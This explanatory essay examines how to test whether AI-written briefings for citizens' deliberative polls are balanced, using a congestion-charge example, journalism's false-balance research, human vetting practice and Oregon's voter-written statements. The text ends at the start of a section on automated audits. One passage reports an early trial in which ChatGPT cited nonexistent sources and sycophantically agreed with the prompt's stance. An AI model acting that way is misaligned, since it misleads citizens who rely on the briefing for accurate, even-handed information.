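# Testing whether AI-written policy briefings are balanced enough for public deliberation

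## What a briefing is for and what "balanced" can mean

A mini-public is a group of citizens who learn about a public question, discuss it and then give their view. Organisers usually pick the members by lot, so that the group resembles the population. Citizens' juries typically have 12 to 25 members, and citizens' assemblies often have a hundred or more. The deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University devised in 1988, is the kind most like a survey. According to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. A random sample, often a few hundred people, first answers a questionnaire. The organisers send everyone a briefing, a document with background facts and the arguments for and against each proposal. The participants then meet, traditionally for a weekend, talk in small groups with trained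 moderators, and put their groups' questions to competing experts. At the end they answer the original questionnaire again.

Public deliberation is meant to answer a question Fishkin poses in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*: what would the public think should be done if people could consider an issue under good conditions? He counts among those conditions access to accurate, evidence-based considerations on both sides, which the briefing is meant to supply. Every participant gets the same briefing before discussion begins, and it determines which proposals they discuss. It can therefore affect major decisions. In 2017, South Korea used a deliberative poll to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors.

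Some evidence suggests that information changes jurors' opinions more than discussion does. In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) studied three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms in Scotland. They surveyed the jurors at the start, after the information phase, after a period of reflection and after the formal deliberation. The information phase consistently changed opinions most. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found the same in an Australian jury on an environmental issue. However, much of a jury's information comes from witnesses, whom the jurors can question, so both results concern information as a whole and apply only indirectly to a printed document.

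A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes in response to instructions (a prompt). It can produce a first draft of a briefing in minutes, while a researcher may need days. The time saved grows with the number of proposals and languages. In 2009, a single deliberative poll brought together people from all 27 countries then in the European Union, speaking 21 languages. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, lists translation and plain-language summaries of technical documents among the ways AI can help participants. He also points out that AI tools in this field have no established international standard or certification framework, so each organiser has to judge alone whether a draft is good enough.

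In an early trial, reported in *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray had ChatGPT write briefing material on assisted dying and other topics. The drafts were clear and covered a range of ethical and legal considerations. However, they lacked case studies and personal testimony, often cited sources that did not exist, and tended to agree with whatever stance was in the prompt, a habit researchers call sycophancy. Newer models may not have these faults to the same degree, but a draft without any of them can still be unfair.

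Some practitioners would not let AI go this far. DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, approves of using AI to turn a dense information pack into a podcast or video, but warns against using it to weigh competing perspectives on citizens' behalf. Drafting a briefing falls between the two, because choosing which eight arguments to print involves some weighing.

### Five ways a briefing can be lopsided

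Suppose a city council is considering charging drivers €8 to enter the centre on weekdays between 7 am and 7 pm and spending the money on buses. It convenes a deliberative poll of 200 residents, and a language model drafts a two-page briefing with half a page of background facts, then four arguments for the charge and four against. The facts come from real cities, since London, Stockholm and Singapore have run such schemes for years and New York began charging in January 2025.

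The draft may leave considerations out. Suppose the four arguments against concern the cost to commuters, the loss of trade for shops, the privacy of drivers whom cameras record, and traffic that moves elsewhere. The draft doesn't mention care workers who drive between clients all day and cross the boundary several times. Each printed argument is fair as it stands, and only a reader who already knows about the care workers will notice the gap. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, describe the same problem in online polls where the public submits more arguments than anybody can read. They call it silent narrowing: the missing reasons never surface, and no individual selection looks censored. They also hold that whoever or whatever selects the arguments gains a large share of the decision. Coverage is how many of the considerations that each side thinks important appear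 in the briefing. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) similarly say that deliberation in general should give attention to every point of view that a significant portion of the population holds.

A briefing can mislead through its choice of facts even when every fact is correct. This is harder to catch than an invented source, which someone can look up. For example, CiTTi Magazine's *New York congestion pricing cuts Manhattan traffic by 11% in first year* reports that officials cited a Cornell University study in which fine-particle pollution inside the charging zone fell by 22%. The transit authority's own evaluation found "no significant change" in pollution levels around the wider region in the early months. The two findings cover different areas and can both be true. According to the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling*, the federal environmental review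 had not predicted significant changes. A briefing that included only the 22% fall and one that included only "no significant change" would both be free of errors, but they would give readers opposite impressions of what happened to the air.

The draft may also give one side weaker arguments than that side has. For example, supporters might get a worked-out case (fewer cars, so faster buses, so more passengers, with a figure for each step), while opponents get only the remark that many drivers are unhappy. A much stronger argument for opponents would be that a flat €8 takes a far larger share of a cleaner's wage than of a lawyer's. An argument's "strength" can mean how convincing readers find it or how far it moves their opinions, and the two may differ.

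Wording and order can also tilt a briefing. New York's official name for its charging area, the Congestion Relief Zone, includes the scheme's intended benefit. An opponent might call the same scheme a driving tax, and Davis notes in *National Economic Panel*, a commentary on a survey of Australian economists, that voters have tended to prefer shiny new infrastructure to new "taxes". Verbs can favor one side too, as when supporters "show" and opponents "claim". If the draft replies to every argument against the charge but to none for it, supporters have the last word four times on one page.

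Finally, a briefing may leave out options. The question "Should the city introduce the charge, yes or no?" doesn't let a resident say that the charge is unfair but would be acceptable with a rebate for poorer households. The economists in Davis's survey disagreed about how to use the revenue. Some wanted it to replace other taxes, one preferred to spend it on public transport, and another suggested paying it back to households in a progressive way. The Japanese government's deliberative poll on energy after the Fukushima disaster gave participants several plans with different mixes of energy, including one that eliminated nuclear power. Options are easily left out of a briefing written by a language model, because a prompt that asks for arguments for and against one proposal excludes the alternatives from the start. This can happen even if all eight arguments are excellent.

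### Rival standards of balance

People may mean different things when they call a briefing balanced. The crudest standard is equal space, meaning four arguments for each side and about the same number of words. The city's draft passes if both columns run to 300 words. Anyone can check this with a word counter, which helps when tempers are high, and a large difference in space does deserve an explanation. But equal space catches almost none of the five faults, since the argument about unhappy drivers could also be stretched to 300 words.

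Under Fishkin's stricter criteria, a briefing is balanced if it provides the "strongest evidence based arguments that can be found" for and against each proposal, and an advisory board with different points of view should vet it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar idea to John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views in their most plausible and persuasive form. This standard can be called equal quality of argument, but that phrase covers both the demand that each side get the best case available to it and the demand that the two cases be equally strong. If the best case for the city charge is better than the best case against it, an author can meet the second demand only by weakening some of the supporters' arguments or making the opponents' look stronger than they are. Fishkin's wording requires only the first demand,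 which is easier to defend. But it is hard to test, because when readers rate one side's arguments lower, the ratings alone don't show whether the model wrote badly or that side had weaker arguments available.

A standard from journalism gives each position weight in proportion to the evidence. Under this standard, the city's briefing would state plainly which claims most specialists accept and which they dispute, and give them space accordingly. The standard works well for the pollution figures, since an author who reports the state of the evidence has to mention both. It helps little with whether an €8 charge is fair to the care worker, because no body of evidence favors one view of what people owe each other over another.

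Equal approval lets the two sides judge the briefing. The city would show the draft to supporters and opponents of the charge, ask whether they approve of it, and compare their answers. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as the one that reaches "maximum equal approval", roughly as much approval as possible from both sides while the two stay level. They argue that neutrality exists to keep a source legitimate and trusted on both sides, as it does for a mediator in a conflict, so one should measure whether it does that. Nobody in the city would have to rule on what counts as a good argument, and a bland draft that annoyed no one but helped no one would score badly. However, both sides can approve of a text that contains an error neither has spotted, or that omits people neither side speaks for. Unequal approval does not prove that a text is biased either, because, as Stray and colleagues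 note, one side might approve less simply because it distrusts AI more.

The most demanding standard is equal influence, which requires that the briefing push readers towards the charge no more than away from it. Suppose support rises from 50% before people read the draft to 60% afterwards. The draft may have been slanted, or readers may have learned something relevant. Deliberative polls are designed to find such shifts, and large ones are routine. In the 2011 South Korean poll on unification, the share who wanted humanitarian aid to the North to continue regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. That change followed the whole event, not just the briefing, but an organiser who insisted on zero movement would have to treat every such result as a sign of bias. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025)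 recounts his view that the three cannot all be achieved at once, and that neutrality of effect is "undoubtedly impossible". Equal influence therefore looks unworkable as a pass mark. It may still be worth measuring as a warning, since a ten-point shift is a reason to investigate the cause.

These standards can rank the same two drafts in opposite orders. Suppose the background section of draft A states that traffic in New York's zone fell by 11% in the first year of charging, a figure from *Less Traffic, Better Transit*, a release by the MTA, which runs the scheme. In a trial, 75% of supporters and 55% of opponents approve of draft A. Draft B is identical except that the sentence reads "experts disagree about whether such charges reduce traffic", and 65% of each side approves. (The approval figures are invented.) Draft B wins by the standard of equal approval, because both sides approve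 of it equally, at the highest equal rate available. It loses by the standard of evidence, because the new sentence misleads readers about what experts think.

### False balance, and the reply from facts and values

Draft B is an example of what critics of journalism call false balance. They object that treating both sides alike misleads people when the facts are lopsided. Climate change is the usual example. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether it does mislead people. He showed them a table counting the views of a panel of experts, who were film critics judging a film in some experiments and economists judging a policy question in others. A control group saw only the table. A second group also saw one comment from an expert on each side, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments. Although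 everyone saw the full count, the people who read the paired comments distinguished less clearly between questions on which the experts largely agreed and questions on which they were split. They perceived less agreement overall, and on the high-agreement questions they were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

This finding is a problem for the obvious remedy, "weight of evidence" reporting, in which the journalist reports both views and also where most experts stand. The BBC Trust, the American broadcaster NPR and the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody have all recommended some version of it. Koehler's readers had that information in numbers, but the paired comments still blurred their sense of where experts stood. However, Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which a statement stressing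 the broad expert consensus reduced the weight people gave to the contrarian side. Together, the two results suggest that a statement of consensus helps, but that a pair of opposed quotations undoes some of its effect. Koehler measured what people believed about the experts, not their own opinions on the policy, and his participants had no weekend of discussion in which to ask someone about the numbers. Still, a briefing with four arguments for and four against is structured much like his paired comments.

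Defenders of the two-column briefing can reasonably reply that equal treatment was never meant for questions of fact. Fishkin describes a deliberative poll as answering a question of political will, about what should be done, with contested facts as part of the material. Stray and colleagues similarly apply their standard to questions such as whether one favours a carbon tax, but not to questions such as whether the climate is changing. Equal approval is therefore not supposed to settle a dispute between draft A and draft B over a traffic figure.

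For the city charge the sorting might go like this.

| Claim | Kind of question | What a fair briefing does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic inside the centre will fall | Fact, largely settled | States it as background, with the likely size and who measured it |
| Traffic just outside the boundary will get worse | Fact, open | States that nobody can say yet, and reports what happened in other cities |
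| Residents will be better off on average | Part fact, part value | Reports how far economists agree, and who might lose |
| Charging people to use streets they already pay for is unfair | Value | Gives both sides their best case |

The top two rows follow what economists wrote when the Kent Clark Center, which polls academic economists, asked them about New York's toll before it began. Most of those who commented expected less traffic inside the zone, and some cited London's experience, though several doubted that the fall would be "substantial". Comments about spillover into neighbouring areas were less certain. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford wrote that anyone who claimed to know the answer was just guessing, and Michael Greenstone of Chicago wrote that "substitution patterns are HARD to predict". A briefing can therefore err by presenting a settled matter as open, or by giving a confident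 forecast about the ring road because it reads better.

Even the settled row needs some care. A briefing can safely say that traffic will fall, but how far and for how long is less certain. One economist quoted a study that found 27% fewer private cars, vans and trucks coming into central London in the year after its charge began. Another thought that London's traffic had since come back, but allowed that it might have been even worse without the charge.

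The reply is less convincing for the third row. Davis reports that 96% of the Australian panel agreed that congestion charges, with the revenue used to lower other taxes, would leave citizens better off on average. Only one member disagreed. Economists in the United States and Europe, who answered the same question, were even surer. An opponent of the city charge might accept all of this and still vote against it, because "on average" adds one person's gain to another's loss, and whether that is the right way to judge a policy is a question of value. Fishkin argues more generally that letting cost-benefit analysis make the decision replaces the public's philosophical answer with a contested one, utilitarianism. The panel itself divided on fairness, with one member expecting the charge to fall more heavily on the better-off and another wanting careful work to identify winners and losers. The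 96% also doesn't apply to the city's proposal as it stands, because the city would spend the revenue on buses rather than on lowering other taxes.

The separation of fact from value therefore applies to one claim at a time. An author can use it to decide how to treat the sentence about traffic and the sentence about fairness, but not to decide which facts to include in the half page of background. That choice can favour a side even when every fact included is settled.

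### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete political neutrality is unattainable in both theory and engineering, which raises the question of whether testing for it is worthwhile. Their theoretical argument is that the ideal of neutrality itself affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. The middle of the political spectrum is not neutral either, because moderate views are also political. Staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality would also be impossible to verify, because the consequences of a decision are uncertain and the decision-maker's intentions cannot be observed.

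The engineering argument is that people with opinions produced the model's training text and feedback, and that its output varies randomly between runs. In the city's case, free entry to the centre is itself a policy with winners and losers, so a briefing that presents the charge as a change and free entry as simply the way things are slightly favours free entry. The objection about intentions matters less, because a tester can examine the document without knowing what anyone meant by it.

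Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth pursuing. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that it "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: the model can refuse, give related information without answering, set out all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the bias. Three apply to a system across all its answers. It can treat all users alike, it can mirror each user's leaning, or its makers can publish what is known about its biases. The eighth applies to the whole market, where people can choose among systems with different biases.

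Most of these approaches are useless to the city. A model that refuses produces no briefing, and one that mirrors its readers would give drivers and cyclists different facts before they meet to deliberate, a danger Weinberg raises about personalised information. Setting out all reasonable viewpoints suits the task best. But as any briefing writer knows, someone must decide what counts as reasonable, the text gets long, and weak views can seem more credible beside strong ones.

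Fisher and colleagues also checked which of the four single-answer techniques models were using at the time. GPT-4o set out several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. Another run of GPT-4o labelled the answers, and human annotators who checked a small sample agreed with its labels 75% of the time. A larger limitation is that the label only shows that several viewpoints are present, so a draft with four feeble arguments against the charge would get the same label as a good one.

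The impossibility argument is right only that nobody can certify the city's briefing as neutral. A reviewer can still show that one draft has better coverage than another, or that a revision has removed a loaded word, and can name the standard by which that is an improvement.

### Testing a document and testing a system

The council could ask whether its two-page draft is balanced, or whether the model that wrote it tends to write balanced briefings. These questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ. Suppose a model drafts a hundred briefings on local questions, and fifty lean clearly towards the proposal while fifty lean equally far against it. The model's average lean is zero, but every group of participants has received an unbalanced briefing. Fisher and colleagues make the general point that a model could be neutral on average and still biased in a specific instance.

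Real models' leanings shift with the subject. In the study by Stray and colleagues, liberals on average approved of the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did. But on a few issues most of the models' defaults leaned conservative, and Grok's leaning changed direction from issue to issue. A council that knew only a model's overall leaning would not know much about what that model would write on road charges.

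Consistency across users can mislead in the same way. Fisher and colleagues use the term "uniform neutrality" for a model giving about the same answer to a request when the information about the person asking changes. The council could test this by requesting the briefing once for the bus company and once for a motorists' association. A large difference between the drafts would be a bad sign, but similar drafts would show only that different users get much the same text, which may still be slanted.

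Testing a system can show an organiser things that no single document can. One missing argument about care workers might be an accident, but the same kind of omission in thirty of forty briefings is a pattern, and a reason to change the prompt or the model. Such tests help an organiser choose a tool, but the organiser still has to check the text that the 200 residents will read, after the last human edit and again in each language, because an editor or a translation can reintroduce a slant that the model had avoided.

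Syed and colleagues would object that both kinds of test measure the wrong thing. In a binding civic process, they argue, a procedure that nobody can reconstruct is unsuitable however well it performs, just as an accurate vote count would be if no one could audit it. They want a published rule to select the arguments from evidence that any participant can retrieve, with no language model involved in that step. Their objection is aimed at a platform that shows each voter a different selection, so it is weaker against a single briefing that every resident can read and dispute before the poll. It still partly applies, because no resident can work out why the model chose those eight arguments over the ninth. The council could partly address this by publishing the prompt and the longer list from which the model chose.

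## How human-written briefings have been checked

A human author can overlook the care workers as easily as a language model can. The usual safeguard is to have a committee of people who disagree about the issue read the briefing before the participants do. Supporters and opponents of the city charge on such a committee would each probably notice if the case for their own side looked thin.

### From the committee to the participants

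A Stanford deliberative poll starts from an agenda, the list of proposals on which participants will give their opinions. Accounts differ on who then writes the briefing. Fishkin (2018) describes an advisory committee with different points of view that creates both the agenda and the briefing. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, give the committee a smaller role, in which it "typically" vets the document for balance and accuracy. A committee that writes the briefing can choose among all the arguments it knows. If it only reviews a draft, it mostly reacts to the arguments already there, and busy reviewers are more likely to object to loaded wording than to a missing argument.

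Fishkin and Luskin also explain that the briefing covers proposals prominent in debate among political elites. This keeps it close to decisions someone might actually make. But if no party or lobby group has taken up a complaint, it may be missing from the draft and never come to the committee's attention. The care workers' complaint could easily be one of these.

Organisers recruit reviewers from universities, companies and campaign groups. Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre for research on democracy, lists the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions as reviewers for a forum on AI agents with participants in the United States and India. Some of these reviewers also sat on the expert panels that answered participants' questions. The overlap seems to have been larger at a 2023 forum on chatbots that Stanford ran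 with Meta. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the committee that vetted the briefing also provided many of the experts. This arrangement is convenient and means panellists know what the participants have read, but it makes the panels a weaker second safeguard. They are supposed to deal with whatever the briefing missed, and an expert who didn't notice a gap as a reviewer may not notice it on the panel either.

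It is less clear how a committee settles its disagreements. Fishkin's criteria require a board with different points of view but include no rule for when its members want opposite changes. Suppose a motorists' association wants the word "tax" in the city's briefing and a cycling group wants it out. If every member has a veto, the briefing may lose every disputed claim, including some that residents ought to hear. If the majority decides, the outcome depends on who picked the members. The organisers may also make the final decision, as they presumably do when the committee is only advisory. The Program for Public Consultation, which surveys Americans on policy, goes further and seeks the approval of advocates on each side.

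The organisers also publish the finished briefing. For a 2021 poll on climate policy, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* page has the document, short video versions, biographies of the panellists and lists of the committee and advisers. The lab posted the briefing for an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law as well. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed rules for algorithms that help make decisions, including in the workplace, healthcare and housing.

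Publishing a briefing lets outsiders object to it. After a poll called Tomorrow's Europe, a writer for openDemocracy asked whether the participants had received enough information, and whether their discussions were as fair as the organisers claimed. The participants had already met, so no answer could have helped them. An organiser who wants objections from the public in time to act on them would have to publish a draft some weeks before the event.

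In online polls, the briefing also shapes the discussion. At the Meta forum, software moderated the small groups and took them through an agenda of 38 proposals with the pros and cons of each. Participants could still raise an argument missing from that list, but only if they thought of it unprompted.

### Inside the climate briefing

The climate poll is a good example of what the procedure produces. According to Tyson and Mendonca (2021), 962 Americans took part, answered 72 substantive questions and talked in 104 groups. Their briefing, the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Climate and Energy* (2021), is a booklet of about 60 pages. It opens with an executive summary and general background, followed by four chapters, one for each small-group session. Each chapter ends with boxes that list the proposal, the arguments for it and the arguments against it in three columns.

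One proposal is that the United States should eliminate greenhouse gas emissions from coal as soon as possible, ideally by 2035. The middle column gives three arguments for it: coal produces more emissions per unit of energy than any other source, wind and solar power could soon replace most of it more cheaply, and America can't persuade other countries to give up coal unless it moves first. The right-hand column gives two arguments against it: many coal jobs are in poor areas with few other jobs at similar wages, and the sacrifice makes no sense if China and India won't do the same. Such imbalances are common across the proposals, with more arguments sometimes in favor and sometimes against.

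| Proposal | Arguments for | Arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| End emissions from coal, ideally by 2035 | 3 | 2 |
| End emissions from natural gas, ideally by 2050 | 3 | 4 |
| Dramatically accelerate solar power | 4 | 4 |
| Set broad national goals, but let states and companies choose how to meet them | 5 | 2 |

Several of these boxes would fail a test of balance based on word count. That is a weak criticism, since jobs and foreign emissions are probably the two objections that most opponents of a coal phase-out would choose. An imbalance of five arguments to two is harder to dismiss, although some of the five overlap. The point that states have different energy resources, for example, appears twice.

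The layout also hides differences among opponents by putting all their objections in one column, whether they think a proposal does too much or too little. One argument listed against a long-term federal budget for the transition is that the threat is existential and the country must deal with it whatever the cost. Someone who thinks climate policy has gone too far would be unlikely to say that. If a tester asks "opponents" whether the column represents them, the answer will depend on which opponents the tester has found.

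The booklet's background chapters state, without using the two-column format, that the climate is warming and that 97% of climate scientists attribute this to human activity. This is consistent with the previous section's distinction between facts and values, because the matter is settled. The organisers' use of "net zero" as a reference point is more open to dispute. Net zero is the point at which people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add, and the organisers chose it on the grounds that most nations have adopted it as a goal. All four energy "pathways" that participants compare reach net zero by 2050. Participants who think the goal is wrong can find arguments against particular proposals, and one proposal would leave the changes to the free market, but no pathway has a less ambitious target.

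The back of the briefing lists about 35 advisers, including people from Shell, the oilfield company Baker Hughes, a Californian business lobby, the Environmental Defense Fund and several universities. Around half were also due to appear as panellists. A sceptical reader can check the list for people likely to have argued against net zero, but there is no record of what any adviser objected to or what the organisers changed in response. The only addition is a note that reviewing the materials "does not denote an endorsement", so the list shows who had a chance to object but isn't evidence that they approved.

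In the opening letter, Fishkin and his colleague Larry Diamond advise participants to start with the videos and the short summaries, and not to worry if they don't finish the rest. Some participants may therefore read only the summary, so a slant there would do more damage than one on page 50. Anyone who checks a briefing, whoever wrote it, should check the summary and the video script as separate texts.

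### What participants' ratings measure

Organisers usually ask participants afterwards what they thought of the event. The policy institute EPI reports that at a deliberative poll in North Macedonia, 69% to 75% of participants rated each part of the event, including the briefing, 8 to 10 out of 10 for helping them clarify their positions. At another poll reported by EPI, more than half gave the briefing the top rating, "extremely valuable". Chang and colleagues report that participants in all four countries at the Meta forum rated the event as a whole 8 out of 10 or higher.

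These high marks are for usefulness. None of the three questions was about balance, and a clear, well-written, one-sided briefing might help people clarify their positions very well. Organisers still sometimes treat high marks as evidence of neutrality. One question in a question-and-answer document from the Stanford Woods Institute is how participants come to accept that the experts are neutral. Part of the reply is that briefings and experts "uniformly get very high ratings".

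Asking participants directly whether a briefing is balanced would be better, but it would still miss the most serious fault, because residents who have never thought about the care workers can honestly call the city's briefing balanced. Participants can much more easily notice a sneering tone or a loaded word, because those appear in the text.

The people who answer are also a friendly audience. At the Meta forum, about 39% of those invited took part, and all of them had already expressed an interest. Participants rate the briefing at the end of an event, after many hours together, often in good company, and some of their goodwill towards the event may carry over to the briefing. An overall figure can also hide a split between groups. If 85% of residents call the briefing fair but nearly all of the other 15% oppose the charge, the organiser has a problem. Low marks are more informative than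 high ones, because participants who feel cheated by a briefing usually have a specific complaint.

### How little organisers record

Stanford's procedure has gaps, but it is unusually well documented. In *Procedural aspects of knowledge creating and sharing in mini-publics*, Przybylska, Mazur and Tencer of the University of Warsaw reviewed 159 articles from 1984 to 2021 to find out how organisers prepare briefing materials. Only 33 articles identify who contributed to the materials, and only 8 of those explain why these people were involved. Another count found that 31 articles describe the preparation procedure, 8 of which mention consulting participants about the materials before deliberation began. "Balance" was the most common term for the content, but only 22 articles use it. Accuracy and accessibility appear in 10 each, inclusiveness in 9 and scientific rigour in 7.

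A briefing may have been checked even if the article doesn't mention it. Journals are short of space, and a political scientist writing about opinion change may see no reason to describe the advisory board. Some of the missing details are probably in project reports that a search of journal databases would not find. Still, readers of this literature mostly have to trust that the participants in these experiments had a fair briefing. Even when an article calls a briefing balanced, it may not have been tested for balance.

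This makes human practice a poor standard for judging AI drafts. Przybylska and colleagues give little reason to think that anyone knows how balanced human-written briefings are, so a model's draft could match a human briefing that was itself lopsided. Human-written briefings are still useful for comparison. If the climate booklet contains an argument that a model's draft on the same proposal lacks, the tester has found a possible gap in the draft, and an argument found only in the draft suggests a possible gap in the booklet.

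Most human briefings have not been proved balanced either, so anyone who rejects every AI draft for lack of proof would have to reject most human briefings too. A human committee does have one advantage, since a resident who wonders why the care workers are missing can ask a member, who may remember the discussion. The council can preserve this advantage if named people review the AI draft and list what they changed.

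### How much harm a lopsided briefing could do

The balance of a briefing matters more if participants still remember what they read once they start talking. The details of the citizens' juries mentioned earlier give some idea of how much it could matter.

Goodin and Niemeyer's jury of 12 people from Far North Queensland filled in a survey at the start, between the information phase and the formal deliberation, and at the end. Most of the change happened during the information phase. That phase lasted three times as long as the deliberation, but Goodin and Niemeyer argue that the changes were not proportional to the time spent. They attribute much of the effect to what they call "deliberation within", in which jurors who know they will soon have to defend a position start arguing with themselves. Participants in a deliberative poll also read their briefing expecting to defend a position soon.

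The 47 jurors in the Scottish study by Thompson and colleagues came from three towns: Coldstream, which had no wind farm nearby; Helensburgh, where a developer was planning one; and Aberfeldy, which already had a large one. Each jury met on two days, two or three weeks apart. On the first day the jurors heard an academic who aimed to be impartial, then two pairs of witnesses, each with one speaker for and one against. The table gives each jury's average score on a scale of support for wind power, from −12 to +12.

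| Jury | At the start | After the witnesses | After the break | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 jurors) | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh (14) | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy (18) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The Helensburgh jury moved seven points against wind power in one day, after a programme that any organiser would have called balanced. The Aberfeldy jury followed the same programme and moved only one point. (In Coldstream, two of the five witnesses were different.) So a seven-point shift doesn't simply measure how slanted the information was. The same arguments may worry people who expect turbines but not people who already live near them. Each town had only 14 to 18 jurors, so the mix of individuals could also explain part of the difference.

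Between the two days, each juror also had a printed handbook with background on climate change and energy, prepared under the oversight of a board that included advocates and opponents of wind farms. The average across all 47 jurors barely changed on this scale during that break, because small movements in the three towns cancelled out. This hints that a document has less effect than a live witness. But the handbook was optional reading, and it came after the witnesses had made their case. In a deliberative poll, the briefing comes first, when many people have thought little about the subject.

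A mini-public held in Ireland in 2011 came closer to isolating the effect of reading, because a control group received the same information packs as the participants but never met to deliberate. Thompson and colleagues report that the control group's opinions changed less than the participants', which suggests that reading alone has less effect than reading followed by discussion. But discussion might not correct a slanted pack. It could just as well make the slant worse, since everyone would be arguing from the same incomplete information.

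A deliberative poll held in Denmark before the 2000 referendum on the euro gives some reason for hope. Organisers tested what participants knew when they arrived. Over the preceding weeks, supporters of the euro had mostly learned facts that suited the "yes" side, and opponents had learned facts that suited the "no" side. During the weekend, each group learned more of the facts it had been avoiding. Fishkin and Luskin take this as a sign that balanced deliberation promotes balanced learning. Participants could learn these facts because they were in the briefing or known to panellists or people on the other side, so the weekend would not have made up for a fact that was missing from the briefing and unknown to everyone there.

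Information can also have unintended effects. At a forum in the divided Iraqi city of Kirkuk, one set of participants only discussed how to govern the city, while another also received a balanced briefing, which listed two advantages and two disadvantages for each of three options. The tendency to rate one's own ethnic group above the others hardly changed among those who only talked, but rose from 0.30 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, among those who also got the briefing. The rise may have occurred because some of the listed points concerned what one group would gain and others would lose. The result is uncertain, because the researchers looked at dozens of attitudes, one of which could have moved by chance, and the two sets of participants differed in several ways from the start.

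None of these studies gave one group a fair briefing and a similar group a lopsided one, so they can't be used to measure how much harm a lopsided briefing does. Control groups in deliberative polls typically get neither the briefing nor the discussion, so comparing them with participants doesn't isolate the briefing's effect. At the Meta forum, for example, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country, but the design can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the panels or the discussion. In 2005, Fishkin and Luskin listed among their open questions how much difference the briefing makes and what would happen if an event had only real-world levels of balance. The safest assumption for the city is that a missing argument could matter a lot if none of the panellists or other residents know it, and much less if one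 of them does.

### Oregon's statements written by voters

Oregon has tried a different approach, asking ordinary voters to write a balanced text. The state's Citizens' Initiative Review gathers 20 to 24 randomly selected voters to study a ballot measure, a proposed law that will soon go to a statewide vote. They question supporters, opponents and background experts over several days, then write a one-page Citizens' Statement. The statement begins with key findings, which are meant to be neutral, followed by what the panel considers the strongest arguments for and against the measure. The state prints the page in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter. The legislature authorised a pilot in 2009 and made the review a regular part of elections in 2011.

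In this system, the people who choose the arguments have heard both campaigns and belong to neither. Committed voters still may not accept the result, because of an effect known as hostile media perception. In the experiment that first described it, published in 1985, Arab and Israeli students watched the same television news about the Middle East, and each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side. If this happened with every briefing, ratings by partisans would be nearly useless, since both sides would complain about even a perfect text.

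Around the 2014 election, researchers tested this on 313 registered Oregon voters who had not yet seen that year's statements. Each voter read either the statement on Measure 90, which would have sent the top two candidates in a single primary to the general election regardless of party, or the one on Measure 92, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. Supporters of a measure rated the printed case for it as stronger than other voters did, and opponents rated it as weaker. Hostile media perception predicts instead that supporters will find the case too weak. Voters' positions on the measure also did not predict whether they saw the key findings as slanted.

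This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask both sides about a briefing. But the voters seem to have rated the arguments partly by whether they agreed with them, so a low score from opponents doesn't mean an argument was badly put.

The voters also rated which way the findings leaned, a question the deliberative polls above left out. On a scale from −2 (strongly against the measure) to +2 (strongly in favour), the average was 0.09, very close to neutral. Opposite answers cancel out in that average, which makes the statements look slightly more balanced than voters judged them to be. Ignoring direction, voters placed the findings an average of 0.76 points from neutral. The two statements also scored differently, at −0.10 for the primaries and +0.25 for food labels, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Two panels had followed the same procedure within a week of each other, yet readers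 put their texts on opposite sides of neutral. Both leans are small, but they suggest that each text needs to be checked even when the procedure is good.

Voters with less faith in public deliberation found the key findings less credible and the arguments on both sides weaker, but they did not see more bias in the findings. Those who felt that the statement told them enough about how the panel was chosen, how it worked and who ran it rated credibility and the arguments on both sides more highly, but they did not see less bias. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show that explaining the process causes people to trust the text. It does show that readers judge credibility and bias separately, so an organiser who asks only whether residents trust a briefing will not find out whether they think it is biased.

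## Automated audits of AI-written arguments

The test of Oregon's statements needed 313 voters to rate two one-page texts. An organiser who wants to compare five language models on forty proposals can't recruit enough readers to do the same. An automated audit uses a model grader, a language model that scores another model's output, for most of the reading. This makes it practical to check thousands of texts, but the scores are only as reliable as the grader. AI companies built their audits to check chatbots, so an organiser also has to work out which results apply to briefings.

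### Matching requests from opposite sides

A paired-prompt test gives a model two requests that differ only in the side they take, then compares the answers. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics in American politics. Its prompts range from "argue that…" and "what research backs up the position that…" to requests for funny stories with a political point.

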